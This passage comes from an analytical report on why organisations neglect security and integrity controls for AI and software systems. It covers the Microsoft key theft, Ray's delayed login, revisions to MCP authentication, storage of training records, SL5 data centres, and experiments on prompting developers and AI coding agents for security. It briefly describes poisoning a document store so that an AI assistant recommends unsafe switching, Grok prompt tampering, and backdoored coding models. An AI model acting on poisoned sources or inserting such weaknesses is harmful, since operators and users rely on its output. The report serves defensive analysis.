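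Microsoft's old systems explain part of the failure. The company told the Board that it had kept the key past its retirement date because strengthening the consumer system had proved unexpectedly difficult. But Google, Amazon and Oracle had put better protection in place. Google reworked its identity system after it was attacked in 2009 in Operation Aurora, which investigators have linked to the same group. The Board concluded that Microsoft "had not sufficiently prioritized rearchitecting its legacy infrastructure". Microsoft could also have added an alarm for old keys cheaply, without rebuilding anything.

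A skills shortage explains almost none of Microsoft's failure. The company had already built automatic replacement of signing keys once, and after the attack it set up a team for each of 46 theories about the theft.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, because it had paid for a premium licence with more detailed logs and had written its own alert to monitor them. Customers on cheaper plans didn't have those logs, so Microsoft was charging extra for a control that would have revealed its own failures. The Board told cloud companies to stop charging extra for security records like these.

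The Board judged that Microsoft's decisions together pointed to a culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". The Board inferred this from the decisions rather than from a manager's admission, but it had more access than any other investigator in these cases.

### What Microsoft changed

After learning of the stolen key, Microsoft cancelled it, fixed the flaw that had opened business mailboxes and replaced its other signing keys between June 24 and July 3, 2023, issuing the new ones from the safer business system. It had put off replacing consumer keys for about two years but did so within ten days, so the age of the system had evidently not made replacement impossible. However, Microsoft was presumably more willing to risk another outage in an emergency.

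Microsoft later stopped reserving its more detailed logs for its premium plan, announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, and changed its security leadership. In January 2024 it disclosed that a different group, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, had got into its corporate email. The group also reached some of its source code and internal systems. The Board took this as a sign that Microsoft had not yet made the necessary changes, although the initiative was only a few months old and could hardly have fixed security across the whole company by then.

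The Board wanted Microsoft to publish a reform plan with dates and to hold senior managers responsible for meeting them. It also suggested that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially, so that the two wouldn't compete for resources, but it did not recommend a particular level of spending. That advice assumes that Microsoft's main constraint was how it used its existing engineers, which a larger security budget alone would not have changed. The Board finished its work in March 2024, too early to judge whether the initiative succeeded.

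### Comparing the missing controls

The costs in this table are rough judgements based on the kind of work involved.

| Incident | Control missing or bypassed | Likely cost | Best explanation of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, 2025 | Review of prompt changes that staff can't skip | Low | Weak enforcement |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Screening of public training text | Low for known sources, high for disguised ones | Unknown |
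| LiteLLM, 2026 | Limits on an outside tool in the build process | Low to moderate | Misplaced trust in a security tool |
| TanStack, 2026 | Safe build settings and internal alarms | Low | Neglect of a known warning |
| OpenAI, 2026 (through TanStack) | Waiting period for new packages, on two computers | Low | Slow introduction of the control |
| Binance, 2026 | Limits on what an internal AI tool could reach | Moderate to high | Probably misjudged risk |
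| Microsoft, 2023 | Automatic key replacement and an alarm for old keys | Moderate to high for replacement, low for the alarm | Low priority, made worse by old design |

Preventing these failures didn't require rare specialists, except possibly in screening for DeepSeek. Old design clearly mattered only at Microsoft. None of the failures is documented as a case of a product launched early without its controls, though haste could explain the access that Binance gave its AI tool. Haste is a better explanation if it includes putting other work ahead of security. Microsoft prioritized features and keeping the service running over security work that nobody outside would notice.

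Most of the missing controls were also cheap, which doesn't fit the economic models well. A company that weighed costs and benefits carefully would have bought an alarm for old keys even if it ignored its customers' losses. The neglect looks more like a result of unclear responsibility, which also came up in interviews, than a calculated refusal to spend.

### How far these reviews can be trusted

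Reviews cover only the failures that somebody detected, and luck played a large part in detecting these. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that people noticed the LiteLLM attack because a bug in the malware crashed their machines. TanStack learned of the attack on it from outside researchers, and admitted that the attack could have stayed hidden far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests. Users noticed the change to Grok because its answers were absurd, and a customer noticed the intrusion at Microsoft. In the DeepSeek case, the person who wrote the text helped announce the result.

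A change to Grok's prompt that made its answers 2% more favourable to one political party would probably have gone unnoticed. The shortage of confirmed cases of model tampering is therefore weak evidence that tampering is rare, though it is no evidence that tampering is common.

Companies wrote most of these accounts themselves, and such accounts can be wrong. In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the intruders had probably obtained the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of that explanation, and told the Board so that November. It corrected the public version only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Without an outside investigator, the mistaken account might still be accepted. Even the Board never learned how the intruders got the key, because Microsoft didn't have the logs.

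Some companies bring in outsiders voluntarily. LiteLLM had a security firm check its last 20 versions. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how the software company, which the TanStack attack also reached, gave the security firm Mandiant access to its logs for an independent audit. Such audits are good for establishing what an intruder touched. They are less likely to reveal whether managers had turned down a budget request the year before, which is the kind of decision the three explanations of underinvestment concern.

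Hindsight also makes missing controls look obvious. The Board listed several protections that would have prevented the intrusion at Microsoft or helped to detect it, and noted that each was already in use at one or more major cloud companies. This shows that the protections were feasible, but not that any single company had them all. Almost any company would fall short of a list that combined the best practices of all its rivals.

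Earlier warnings are a fairer test, because managers had them at the time. xAI had the February incident, TanStack had years of advice from GitHub, OpenAI had the Axios attack, Binance had the compromised computer in June, and Microsoft had known since at least 2011 that skilled groups were after authentication keys. OpenAI and Binance did act, but did too little or moved too slowly. xAI and TanStack have a weaker defence, because the fixes were cheap and the warnings were about almost exactly what later went wrong. But large companies receive many warnings, and the reviews don't cover those that managers ignored without harm.

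The choice of cases probably also hides the skills shortage. Most of these organisations are technology companies with capable engineers, and they published reviews partly because they had people who could investigate. A hospital with no security staff may never find out that someone altered its AI system, and if it did, it might have nobody to write the review.

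## Adding controls to systems already in use

Microsoft was the only organisation where reviewers clearly blamed old design, but few of the organisations they covered run much old equipment. A legacy system can be a utility's database from the 1980s or an AI tool released without a login in 2024. The database is hard to change because few people understand it, while the AI tool is easy to change but may have thousands of users who must all adapt.

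### Why a retrofit costs more

Adding a login to a program is easier before release, when few other programs connect to it. Five years later, a billing script, a monitoring screen and a supplier's maintenance tool may all connect to it, and often nobody has a list of these connections. Each will stop working when the login goes live unless the engineer finds and updates it first. If the people who set these programs up have left without writing anything down, even a harmless-looking setting can take days to understand.

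Older components also tend to accept any request that arrives over the network, because their designers assumed that only insiders could reach them. Adding a login to one component may cut it off from connected components that cannot send a password. The engineer then has to change those too, perhaps all in one night.

Many systems can't be taken offline overnight to add controls. A power grid or payment network runs all the time, and its operators may be able to stop parts of it for only a few hours a year. Microsoft was similarly worried about disruption when it stopped replacing its consumer signing keys after a manual replacement contributed to an outage.

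People also come to rely on the insecure behaviour. A team may share one account so that anyone can cover for a sick colleague, or run a nightly job that works only because the system doesn't require a password. To them, the new control looks like a fault. These obstacles may partly explain why only 21% of the security professionals Cisco surveyed said their organisation could switch on a new control within six months.

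In a hypothetical example, adding a login to a tool costs its maker $200,000 in programming, and each organisation that uses the tool spends $500 handing out passwords and repairing scripts. If the maker adds the login at launch, when 100 organisations use the tool, the total cost is $250,000. If it waits three years, until 20,000 organisations use the tool, the total is $10.2 million. The maker pays $200,000 either way, so it has little reason to add the login early.

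This weakens the case for releasing early and patching later. Arora, Caulkins and Telang assumed that a patch costs about the same however many customers install it. That fits a bug fix that changes nothing for the user, but adding a login creates extra work for every customer.

Building in a login from the start isn't always cheaper, though. If only one new tool in 50 ever reaches 20,000 users, giving all 50 a login at launch costs $12.5 million, which is more than adding one later to the tool that succeeds. That comparison leaves out any break-ins before the login is added. Designers can also cheaply leave room for a login, for example by giving every request a password field that nothing checks yet.

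### Old systems with AI attached

Companies and public utilities are now connecting AI to systems with all of these problems. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed research on AI security in critical infrastructure such as energy, water and health care. They found that researchers often test defences offline, on models whose inner workings they can examine. But operators have equipment that can't stop, short maintenance windows, and suppliers that don't reveal how their products work. A defence that needs full access to the model or frequent retraining may therefore be unusable, even if it works well in the laboratory.

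False alarms also matter more in these settings. A filter that wrongly blocks one chatbot answer in a thousand is a nuisance, but a control that wrongly shuts down a pump could do more damage than the attack it guards against, so an operator who refuses such a control may be right.

Thapa and colleagues illustrate the integrity problem with an electricity company whose AI assistant reads engineering manuals, incident reports and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure. An operator under time pressure accepts it. A false entry in an old document store used to mislead one reader at a time, but once an AI assistant reads the store, its contents in effect become part of the AI's instructions, a use the store's designers never planned for.

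The review synthesises other people's research and doesn't count how many operators wanted a control but gave up on it. It makes a good case that old equipment obstructs some controls, but it can't show how much of the missing protection is due to that equipment.

Thapa and colleagues also recommend a cheaper approach called bounded deployment, which means limiting what the AI can do, requiring human approval for risky actions and keeping a way to undo them. Much of this work is done on the new connection rather than the old system. A company could give an assistant a read-only copy of a 1980s database, log every query and record a hash of each document the assistant reads, without changing the database's code. If anyone on the network can edit the original database, the company would still have to fix that.

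Governments publish better figures on old systems than companies do. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that the federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems, both modern and old. It also reported that agencies had finished modernising three of the ten critical old systems it had singled out in 2019. In Britain, the National Audit Office counted 228 legacy systems in government departments in March 2024, and about half had no fully funded plan to fix them.

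Public bodies probably leave these systems unrepaired because they lack the money, and because an official who breaks a working benefits system will get more blame than one who leaves it vulnerable. Competition can't be the reason, since public bodies don't compete to bring products to market. Neither set of figures shows how many of these systems have AI attached.

### Three years to give Ray a login

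Ray is free software that spreads AI work, such as training or serving a model, across a group of computers called a cluster. It runs whatever code it receives, and its security guidance makes the people who deploy it responsible for keeping untrusted code out. Until November 2025, Ray didn't enforce any login, so anyone who could reach a cluster's control page could run programs on that cluster. If the cluster served a model, such a program could replace the model's weights.

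In November 2023 security researchers published reports of five flaws in Ray, including the missing login. By November 30 Anyscale, the company behind Ray, had fixed the other four, which needed changes only to Ray's own code. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argued that the missing login was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug", because users were supposed to protect the network around the cluster. Anyscale had chosen not to add a login because it feared that users would rely on it and neglect the network, but it promised to add one in a future release.

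Saglam (2025) announced the login in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* on November 21, 2025, almost two years after it was promised. It uses a token, a long random password that every machine in the cluster and every program connecting to it must share. Ray's *Token Authentication* describes passing the token through three parts of the software, so adding the login took substantial engineering. But Anyscale already had a similar login on its commercial service, so a lack of skill is an unlikely reason for the delay. Ray's lack of a login also gave users a reason to buy the commercial service, though no published evidence shows that this affected the decision.

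Ray's age doesn't explain those two years very well either. Anyscale attributed them to its view of where security belongs. The difficulty of retrofitting became visible only once the login existed and the developers had to decide whether to switch it on for everybody. They left it off at first to make the move easier for existing users.

Someone then registered the insecure default as a separate vulnerability. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the registration was withdrawn because the default was consistent with the vendor's own security model. The registration also conflicted with the 2023 entry for the missing login. A vendor's decision about what its product is meant to protect can therefore affect whether outsiders may call a missing control a flaw.

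According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turned the login on for new clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 extends it to all clusters. Version 2.59 came out on October 2, 2026, but on November 29 PyPI still listed 2.60.1 as the newest release. So three years after Anyscale promised the feature, clusters spread over many machines still ran without a login unless their owners had turned it on.

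The documentation also lists what the change will break. From Ray 2.61, users can't manually start a cluster's main machine until someone has created a token. Other machines need the same token to join the cluster, and colleagues need it to submit work from their laptops. Programs that collect performance statistics will stop working unless the owner gives them the token or exempts the statistics from the login.

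At the halfway stage in version 2.59, the main machine turned the login on if it found a token, but machines added by hand ignored the token unless someone had changed a setting. Those machines then failed to join, even when they ran on the same computer. This behaviour is documented, but the documentation doesn't say how many users ran into it.

Many users probably had not yet received the new default. According to pepy.tech's *ray*, the eight most popular versions made up about 53% of downloads in the quarter to October 2026, and all eight offered the login but left it off by default. The count includes automated downloads, so it is a poor measure of how many clusters were running, but it suggests that a safer default reaches users slowly.

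Old versions can stay in use for a long time after a fix. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a different Ray flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that version 2.52 had fixed it nine months earlier and that users only had to upgrade. Saglam advises looking for old versions in saved build files and long-running notebooks, which suggests that they survive there.

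That flaw also weakens the argument for trusting the network. A developer running Ray on a laptop could be attacked just by visiting a malicious web page in Firefox or Safari. The page could make the browser send commands to Ray, which accepted them because they came from the same machine. The attacker didn't need to break into the network, and requiring an authentication token would have stopped the attack.

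The token is still a weak integrity control. Everyone on a cluster shares it, so a log of requests can't show which employee replaced a model. It also never expires, and it travels unencrypted unless the owner sets up encryption separately. Anyscale's worry in 2023 that users would mistake a simple login for real security was reasonable, but it was a better reason to write careful documentation than to have no login.

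### A protocol that changed while companies built on it

The designers of the Model Context Protocol added a login in public, while others were already building on it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the protocol, confirms that they first designed it for programs on a single computer, where a login has little use.

The designers have revised the login rules four times since the first version. The rules use OAuth, a common standard that lets a program act for a user with a limited pass instead of the user's password.

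| Version | What changed in the login rules | Work for existing software |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No login framework | None |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth | Remote servers need a login added |
| June 2025 | A separate service issues passes, and each pass names the server it is for | Servers point to that service, and clients name the server |
| November 2025 | Easier ways to find the login service, and permission in stages | Servers and clients add support |
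| July 2026 | Clients check which service replied and keep its credentials separate | Clients register again if the service changes |

Each revision fixed something that builders had already used. According to the June changelog in Model Context Protocol (2025), the naming rule was meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining passes. A company that had followed the March rules therefore had to change its software within three months. The protocol also changed outside the login rules. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists support for sending requests in batches among the March additions, and the June version removed it.

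A company that waited for the rules to settle would have avoided some of this work, which is a legitimate reason to delay, at least for a tool with no access to anything important. But a company that put its server on the internet while it waited was relying on strangers not to find it. Two in five of the live servers that Zhou and colleagues found still had no login.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol fixed problems for ordinary users as well as security holes. Some login services had been rejecting desktop and command-line programs, which Model Context Protocol (2026) attributes to a detail the programs had failed to declare when registering. The designers also marked the existing registration method for removal but kept it working for now. Existing users don't have to switch immediately, but both methods must be supported for a while.

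The release also made extensive changes unrelated to logins. The Agentic AI Foundation expected most servers that only look things up to need modest updates, and those that remember a user's session or run remotely to need a broader review. The cost of the login fixes therefore can't be separated from the cost of the other changes.

Combining the changes could help security, though. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a remote server can now run behind much simpler equipment, which should make it cheaper to operate. A company that upgrades to save money will also get the login fixes, even if it would not have paid for them separately.

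Adding controls late disrupts more people if a system's use has grown. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, four times the number at the start of the year. Downloads aren't the same as users, but if use grew at even roughly that rate, the same change would have disrupted far fewer people in January than in July.

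### Checking a model is cheap, recording its history is not

Some integrity controls, such as hashing a model's weights, are easy to add late. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. A machine that hashes 2 gigabytes a second can hash the whole model in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Doing this once a day takes 1.2% of the day, and the machine can usually keep serving users meanwhile. A company could start immediately, without changing the model or knowing how it was trained.

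Recording how the model was trained takes far more storage. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally store a snapshot at every training step, but they expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. If training takes 100,000 steps and the weights take up 2 terabytes per snapshot, the weights alone would fill 200 petabytes. Many training programs also keep two running averages for each weight, often at four bytes apiece, which would add 8 terabytes to each snapshot.

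| What the developer keeps | Storage |
|---|---|
| One 32-byte hash for each step | 3.2 megabytes |
| Weights every 1,000 steps | 200 terabytes |
| Weights at every step | 200 petabytes |
| Weights and running averages at every step | 1,000 petabytes |

Saving the weights at each of the 100,000 steps would mean storing 2 terabytes per step. At an assumed $10 per terabyte per month, that would cost $2 million a month, while saving them every thousandth step would cost $2,000. If the steps take 90 days, the developer would also have to write each 2-terabyte copy in about 78 seconds to save every step.

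The cheap records are worth having, but they prove less. A hash from training step 40,000 can show that nobody has altered the saved copy of that step, but like a signature, it can't show that the step was run as recorded. Checking that would require running the step again and getting the same result. Banerjee and Aarne call reproducible training a promising direction that needs more research.

Developers can fill part of the gap by recording which documents go into each training step. If each step used 10,000 documents and each document had an eight-byte number, the record for a run of 100,000 steps would take 8 gigabytes. If someone later discovered a poisoned document, the developer could see which steps used it and go back to a checkpoint from before the first of them.

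Training records can't be created afterwards. A developer that begins logging halfway through a run can't recover the first half, and a company that downloads a finished model can't recover a history its publisher never kept. The difficulty of retrofitting is therefore a reasonable defence for a model released last year but a weak one for the next training run, where the developer can start by keeping the small records from the first step.

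### Buildings, chips and people

At the highest security levels, buildings and chips are among the things that are hard to retrofit. Thiergart and colleagues deliberately began their March 2026 draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5) with the requirements that take years to meet. These cover construction, hardware purchases and building up an organisation's abilities, which the draft says companies can't retrofit quickly once the need becomes urgent. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* calls for them to be able to switch to it within three to six months of deciding to.

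Some of the requirements would be very awkward for an existing data centre to meet. The draft calls for rooms that block radio signals, built to American intelligence agencies' rules, and for networks with no outside connection. Each protected store of model weights would have to stay inside one building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Anything over the limit would travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make training one model across several distant sites infeasible. If so, a developer that already trains this way would have to change its training methods as well as its facilities.

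Changes to chips take even longer. The draft calls for AI chips that can protect a model even when an intruder controls the computer around them. It says that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips some of this protection depends on the computer's main processor. Chip makers settle such features years ahead, so a developer that asks too late will have to wait for a later generation. As a workaround, the draft mentions running only fixed, pre-checked programs on the chip, which needs no help from the manufacturer but may complicate the developer's own work.

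Whether to pay for controls early depends on how likely they are to be needed. In a hypothetical case, shielding a hall during construction costs $20 million, while rebuilding it later costs $100 million. Shielding during construction is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above 20%. That threshold does not account for the time lost to rebuilding, which may matter more. A developer whose model suddenly needed SL5 protection would have to pause work or continue with weak protection during the rebuilding.

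RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic, but about a narrower task. It proposes purpose-built SL5 centres for running finished models and says companies can build them now with proven technology. The design strictly divides the system into parts and uses data diodes, which let information through in only one direction. It also uses mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components.

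This is consistent with the draft standard because RAND's centres are new buildings that only serve models, while the draft also covers training, where the weights and code change constantly. RAND accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The parts are proven but the whole centre isn't yet, and RAND calls for detailed design and prototypes next.

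A commercial developer that updates its serving software every week would struggle to use a data centre whose software is fixed. The obstacle is the loss of flexibility, which would remain even if the building were free.

The data centres going up in the current construction boom will be the legacy systems of the 2030s. Townsend reports in SecurityWeek that an analysis by Lava Labs found existing data centres can't serve as the blueprint for AI ones. Companies that want official security guidance for AI data centres have had to wait, because NIST was taking comments on its draft until September 25, 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. Companies that broke ground before then had to guess what the guidance would contain, and may have to retrofit. Those that had read RAND's 2024 report should have found some of it easy to guess.

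### Android and the option of leaving old code alone

Google's experience with Android is good evidence that a company can make its systems much safer without first repairing everything old. Memory-safety flaws are mistakes in how a program handles memory, and attackers often use them to take control of a device. Google reported in 2024 that these flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. Their number had also fallen, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in languages that prevent such mistakes, and left most of the old code as it was.

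This worked because memory flaws are concentrated in new and recently changed code. Old code becomes safer if nobody disturbs it, because people find and fix its flaws over the years. Rewriting it would have cost a great deal and removed relatively few flaws.

Integrity controls only partly follow this pattern. An old system without a login stays as open as it was on its first day, and the risk may grow as more attackers learn about it. Hidden backdoors don't go away with time either. So the argument for leaving old code alone is weak for a 1980s database that any employee can edit.

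The case for adding controls only to new systems is much stronger for AI models, because companies replace them quickly. Suppose a company signs or hashes every model it adopts from now on, leaves its existing models alone, and retires half of the remaining old ones each year. After three years, only 12.5% of the unprotected models would be left, and the company could check those by hand or shut them down. The approach fails if the company keeps making exceptions, and the publishers who ignored finished conversions to Safetensors show how hard habits are to change.

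Google also had an advantage with Android that few companies share. It controlled the code and the tools, so it could decide that new parts would use a safer language. A hospital that buys its systems from 40 suppliers can ask for controls in its next contracts, but it can't decide how the suppliers build those systems.

### What AI changes about old code

AI has made some of this work much cheaper. In August 2025, DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, so an equivalent fix probably costs less.

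Planted flaws are an easier test than a neglected company system, because the organisers know what a correct fix looks like and can check it automatically. Old systems often have no automatic tests, but AI can help write them. It can also read undocumented code and list the programs that connect to it, which directly reduces two of the main sources of cost in a retrofit, lost documentation and unknown dependencies.

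The effect on the total cost may be smaller. In the login example, if AI cuts the maker's programming cost by 90%, from $200,000 to $20,000, the total falls only from $10.2 million to about $10 million, because users bear nearly all of it. If AI agents also halve the work for each user, the total falls to about $5 million, still 20 times what the login would have cost at launch.

Ray is a rough test of this reasoning. Its login code was ready in November 2025, and a year later the developers were still moving users over to it. Better coding tools could hardly have shortened that wait, which was there to give people time to hand out tokens and adjust their own systems. AI also can't create a maintenance window or repair a supplier's closed product that the operator has no right to change.

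AI repairs to old code need their own integrity controls. A company that lets a coding model rewrite thousands of old files trusts that nobody has tampered with the model, and a backdoored model could put the same weakness in every file. Tests and a second reviewer reduce that risk, but review takes staff time, which becomes the main expense once AI can write the code cheaply. A company with little time for review could start with controls outside the old code, such as hashing the files it serves or limiting what an AI agent can access.

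## Experiments and rule changes that altered security effort

Surveys, interviews and incident reviews record what companies did under the pressures they faced. An experiment can change one pressure while the people and their equipment stay the same. If security then improves, a lack of skill or an old system wasn't the only obstacle. The most relevant experiments deal with passwords, web applications and spam. They test how people respond to a request or to publicity, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies would treat the integrity of an AI model.

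### Asking developers for security

Websites shouldn't store users' passwords as plain text. The accepted method is to add random characters to each password and store a hash of the result, which a thief can't easily turn back into the password. Free code for this has been available for years.

In studies from 2017 and 2018, 40 computer science students built a registration page. The researchers told half of them to store passwords securely, and 12 of those 20 did so to some degree, while none of the other 20 did. Of the 28 students with insecure solutions, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer.

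Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested whether freelance developers store passwords more securely when asked to. They posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers for €100 or €200 each. They asked about half for secure storage and didn't mention it to the rest. Excluding one freelancer who suspected a study, 13 of the 21 who were asked sent a secure first version, compared with 4 of the 21 who weren't.

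Solutions counted as "secure" even if they used outdated methods that attackers can break quickly. Only six of the 21 people who were asked for security scored five or more on the researchers' seven-point scale, and only two of the others did. Asking for security made people much more likely to attempt it, but most still didn't use a good method.

The researchers also went back to 18 freelancers who had stored passwords as plain text and asked them to fix it. Twelve then sent something that counted as secure, and the median time for the fix was about three hours. These twelve could do the job at least crudely, but hadn't because nobody had mentioned it. The other six used methods that can be reversed with the right key or, in some cases, without one. They lacked the skills, and some were confident that their solution was safe.

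Doubling the pay from €100 to €200 had no statistically significant effect on security. Eleven of 22 freelancers paid €200 sent a secure first version, against six of 20 paid €100, but with about ten people in each group the study could detect only very large effects. Pay did affect whether freelancers took the job. When the offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 accepted €100 and 14 of 20 accepted €200. One freelancer asked for another €20 to add security. Developers evidently regard security as extra work with its own price, so a client who doesn't ask for it may get a cheaper product without knowing that security was left out.

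Freelancers on a one-off job have less reason to think ahead than permanent staff, but the result fits the interviews with data scientists who had never heard that defending a model was part of their work. An engineer is in much the same position when a manager asks for a new model in service by Friday and doesn't mention checking its hash.

Skill seems to matter more once all developers have been asked to consider security. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build a small web application and told all of them to pay attention to security. One group worked without AI, one with the free version of Google's Gemini and one with the paid version. They found no significant difference in security between the groups, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. Naiakshina and colleagues had found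 no effect of experience, but their sample was about a quarter of the size.

### Asking AI coding agents

AI now writes a large share of new software, so how it handles security when nobody mentions it matters as much as how a freelancer does. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked five AI coding set-ups for a "production-ready" login system. Four of the five hashed passwords with a strong method without being told to, far better than the freelancers of 2019 managed. But none locked an account after repeated wrong guesses.

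When the request included the word "secure", one of the five tools added a lockout. Four added one when NIST's password guidance was pasted in, and all five did when told to check their own code against that guidance, so the tools had been able to write the feature all along. The study covered only 20 programs, so the exact counts mean little, but Naiakshina and colleagues found the same pattern in people.

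In a much larger experiment, Andročec (2026, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*) wrote 100 specifications for web applications and gave each to two agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each agent built every application twice, once from the plain specification and once with a single paragraph of security requirements added. Automatic scanners then checked all 400 applications. The added paragraph cut the average number of reported problems from about 20 to 13.5, and the proportional drop was similar for both agents. In the code the agents wrote themselves, serious problems fell from 103 to 54.

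The applications that included the security paragraph also relied on about twice as many outside packages, and the number of serious known flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344. Three packages accounted for all the added flaws. Twelve applications met the same requirements with other packages and had no serious flaws of this kind. The extra packages are not purely a gain for integrity, because each adds a supplier that an attacker could compromise, as happened at TanStack.

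Scanner reports aren't confirmed vulnerabilities, and Andročec didn't test whether an unrelated paragraph of the same length would also have changed the code. But the agents' skill and the system's age were the same in both versions, so neither can explain the difference.

Asking an AI model for secure code can also reduce the number of programs that work. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compares a model given specific security requirements with one given no reminder, on 28 attempts each. Of the programs that worked, 86% withstood every attack with the requirements, compared with 65% without them. Those percentages imply that about 21 programs worked with the requirements and 26 without, so almost the same number both worked and withstood every attack (18 and 17). A manager who counts only working programs would see the requirements as reducing output.

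Asking for security seems to help less in existing software. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 186 feature requests for real projects without mentioning security. The best combination of agent and model produced working code for 57% of them and secure code for 11.8%. Hints about the likely weakness improved security but reduced the share of working solutions by seven percentage points. These were 2025 models, and today's would presumably do better. Andročec attributes the difference to new applications having no settings yet, so the request arrives just as the agent is choosing them. This agrees with the engineering evidence that controls are cheapest to add at the start of a project.

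People often don't ask AI for secure code, or don't ask well enough. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 live applications that AI had written almost entirely and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. In separate tests, asking for production-ready code and using an agent set up for security helped most, but neither eliminated vulnerabilities.

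### Publishing companies' security records

Developers responded to a request from the client who paid them, but nobody pays companies to protect outsiders. He, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation*, tried publicity instead. They estimated the security of 7,919 American organisations from the spam that left each one's network. Most spam comes from computers that criminals have secretly taken over, so an organisation that sends a lot of it probably has other security problems too.

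The researchers randomly divided the organisations into three matched groups. The first received no information. Each organisation in the second received private emails in January and March 2014 with its spam volume, the addresses of the machines responsible and its rank among similar organisations. The third group received the same information, along with a warning that anyone could look it up on a public website.

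Neither private nor public reports had a significant effect across all organisations. Among the quarter that had sent the most spam, organisations with public reports sent less than the comparison group over the next six months. The 2015 estimate works out to a reduction of about a quarter, while *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, Brooks's University of Texas article about the published study, puts it at a third. Private reports had no significant effect over the six months, although they may have cut the largest spammers' volume by around 15% in the two months just after the emails arrived.

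The organisations in the public group had no better staff or newer systems than those in the private group, and both received the same list of infected machines, so the only difference was the threat to their reputation. The large spammers could evidently have cleaned up at least part of their networks earlier, but the information alone wasn't enough to make most of them act. This is hard to explain by a skills shortage, and it counts against the idea that companies don't know about their problems.

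The study's effect appeared only after the researchers split the sample by earlier spam volume, and searching several subgroups can turn up an effect by chance. A later version of the study, *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016), used other statistical methods and again found the effect among large spammers. The website was obscure, so a well-known public rating might work better.

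In the first months after the emails, organisations in industries dominated by a few large companies responded more than those in industries with many competitors. He and colleagues suggest that companies under heavy competition cut security to save money, while those with comfortable profits can afford to improve it. The difference wasn't significant over the full six months, so it only weakly supports the view that competition leads companies to neglect security.

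A related experiment in six Asian economies found a limit to this kind of pressure. Firms were more likely to deal with spam from their own infected computers than with fraudulent websites on their servers, according to UBC Sauder, the University of British Columbia's business school. Most of the firms with such websites were hosting providers, so the sites probably belonged to their customers and the victims were strangers. The theory of outside losses predicts this difference.

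Spam is suited to public rankings because outsiders can count it. AI companies could likewise be ranked by their number of unsigned models or servers that don't require a login. Outsiders couldn't count hidden backdoors, though, and a company trying to improve its rank might move staff from unmeasured work to measured work.

### What the new rules cover

Laws could apply the same pressures to every company at once. Several recent laws mention tampering, but most are too new for anyone to have measured whether they work.

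| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover tampering? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach-notification laws | Organisations that hold personal data | Rarely, and not for models | A modest fall in identity theft in the US |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Yes, in products | None yet |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general models and of high-risk AI systems | Yes, and it names poisoning for high-risk systems | None yet |
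| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Yes, for unreleased weights | None yet |
| NIST draft SP 800-239 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Yes, for data, models and firmware | None, as it is a draft |

Breach-notification laws are the oldest of these rule changes. California's took effect in 2003, and every US state now has one. They require organisations to tell people when someone has obtained their personal data. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that the state laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. The estimate doesn't show whether companies spent more on security, because identity theft may have fallen as warned customers protected themselves. European data protection law also counts the unlawful alteration of personal data as a breach, but neither it nor the state laws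 would normally require a company to report that someone had altered its AI model.

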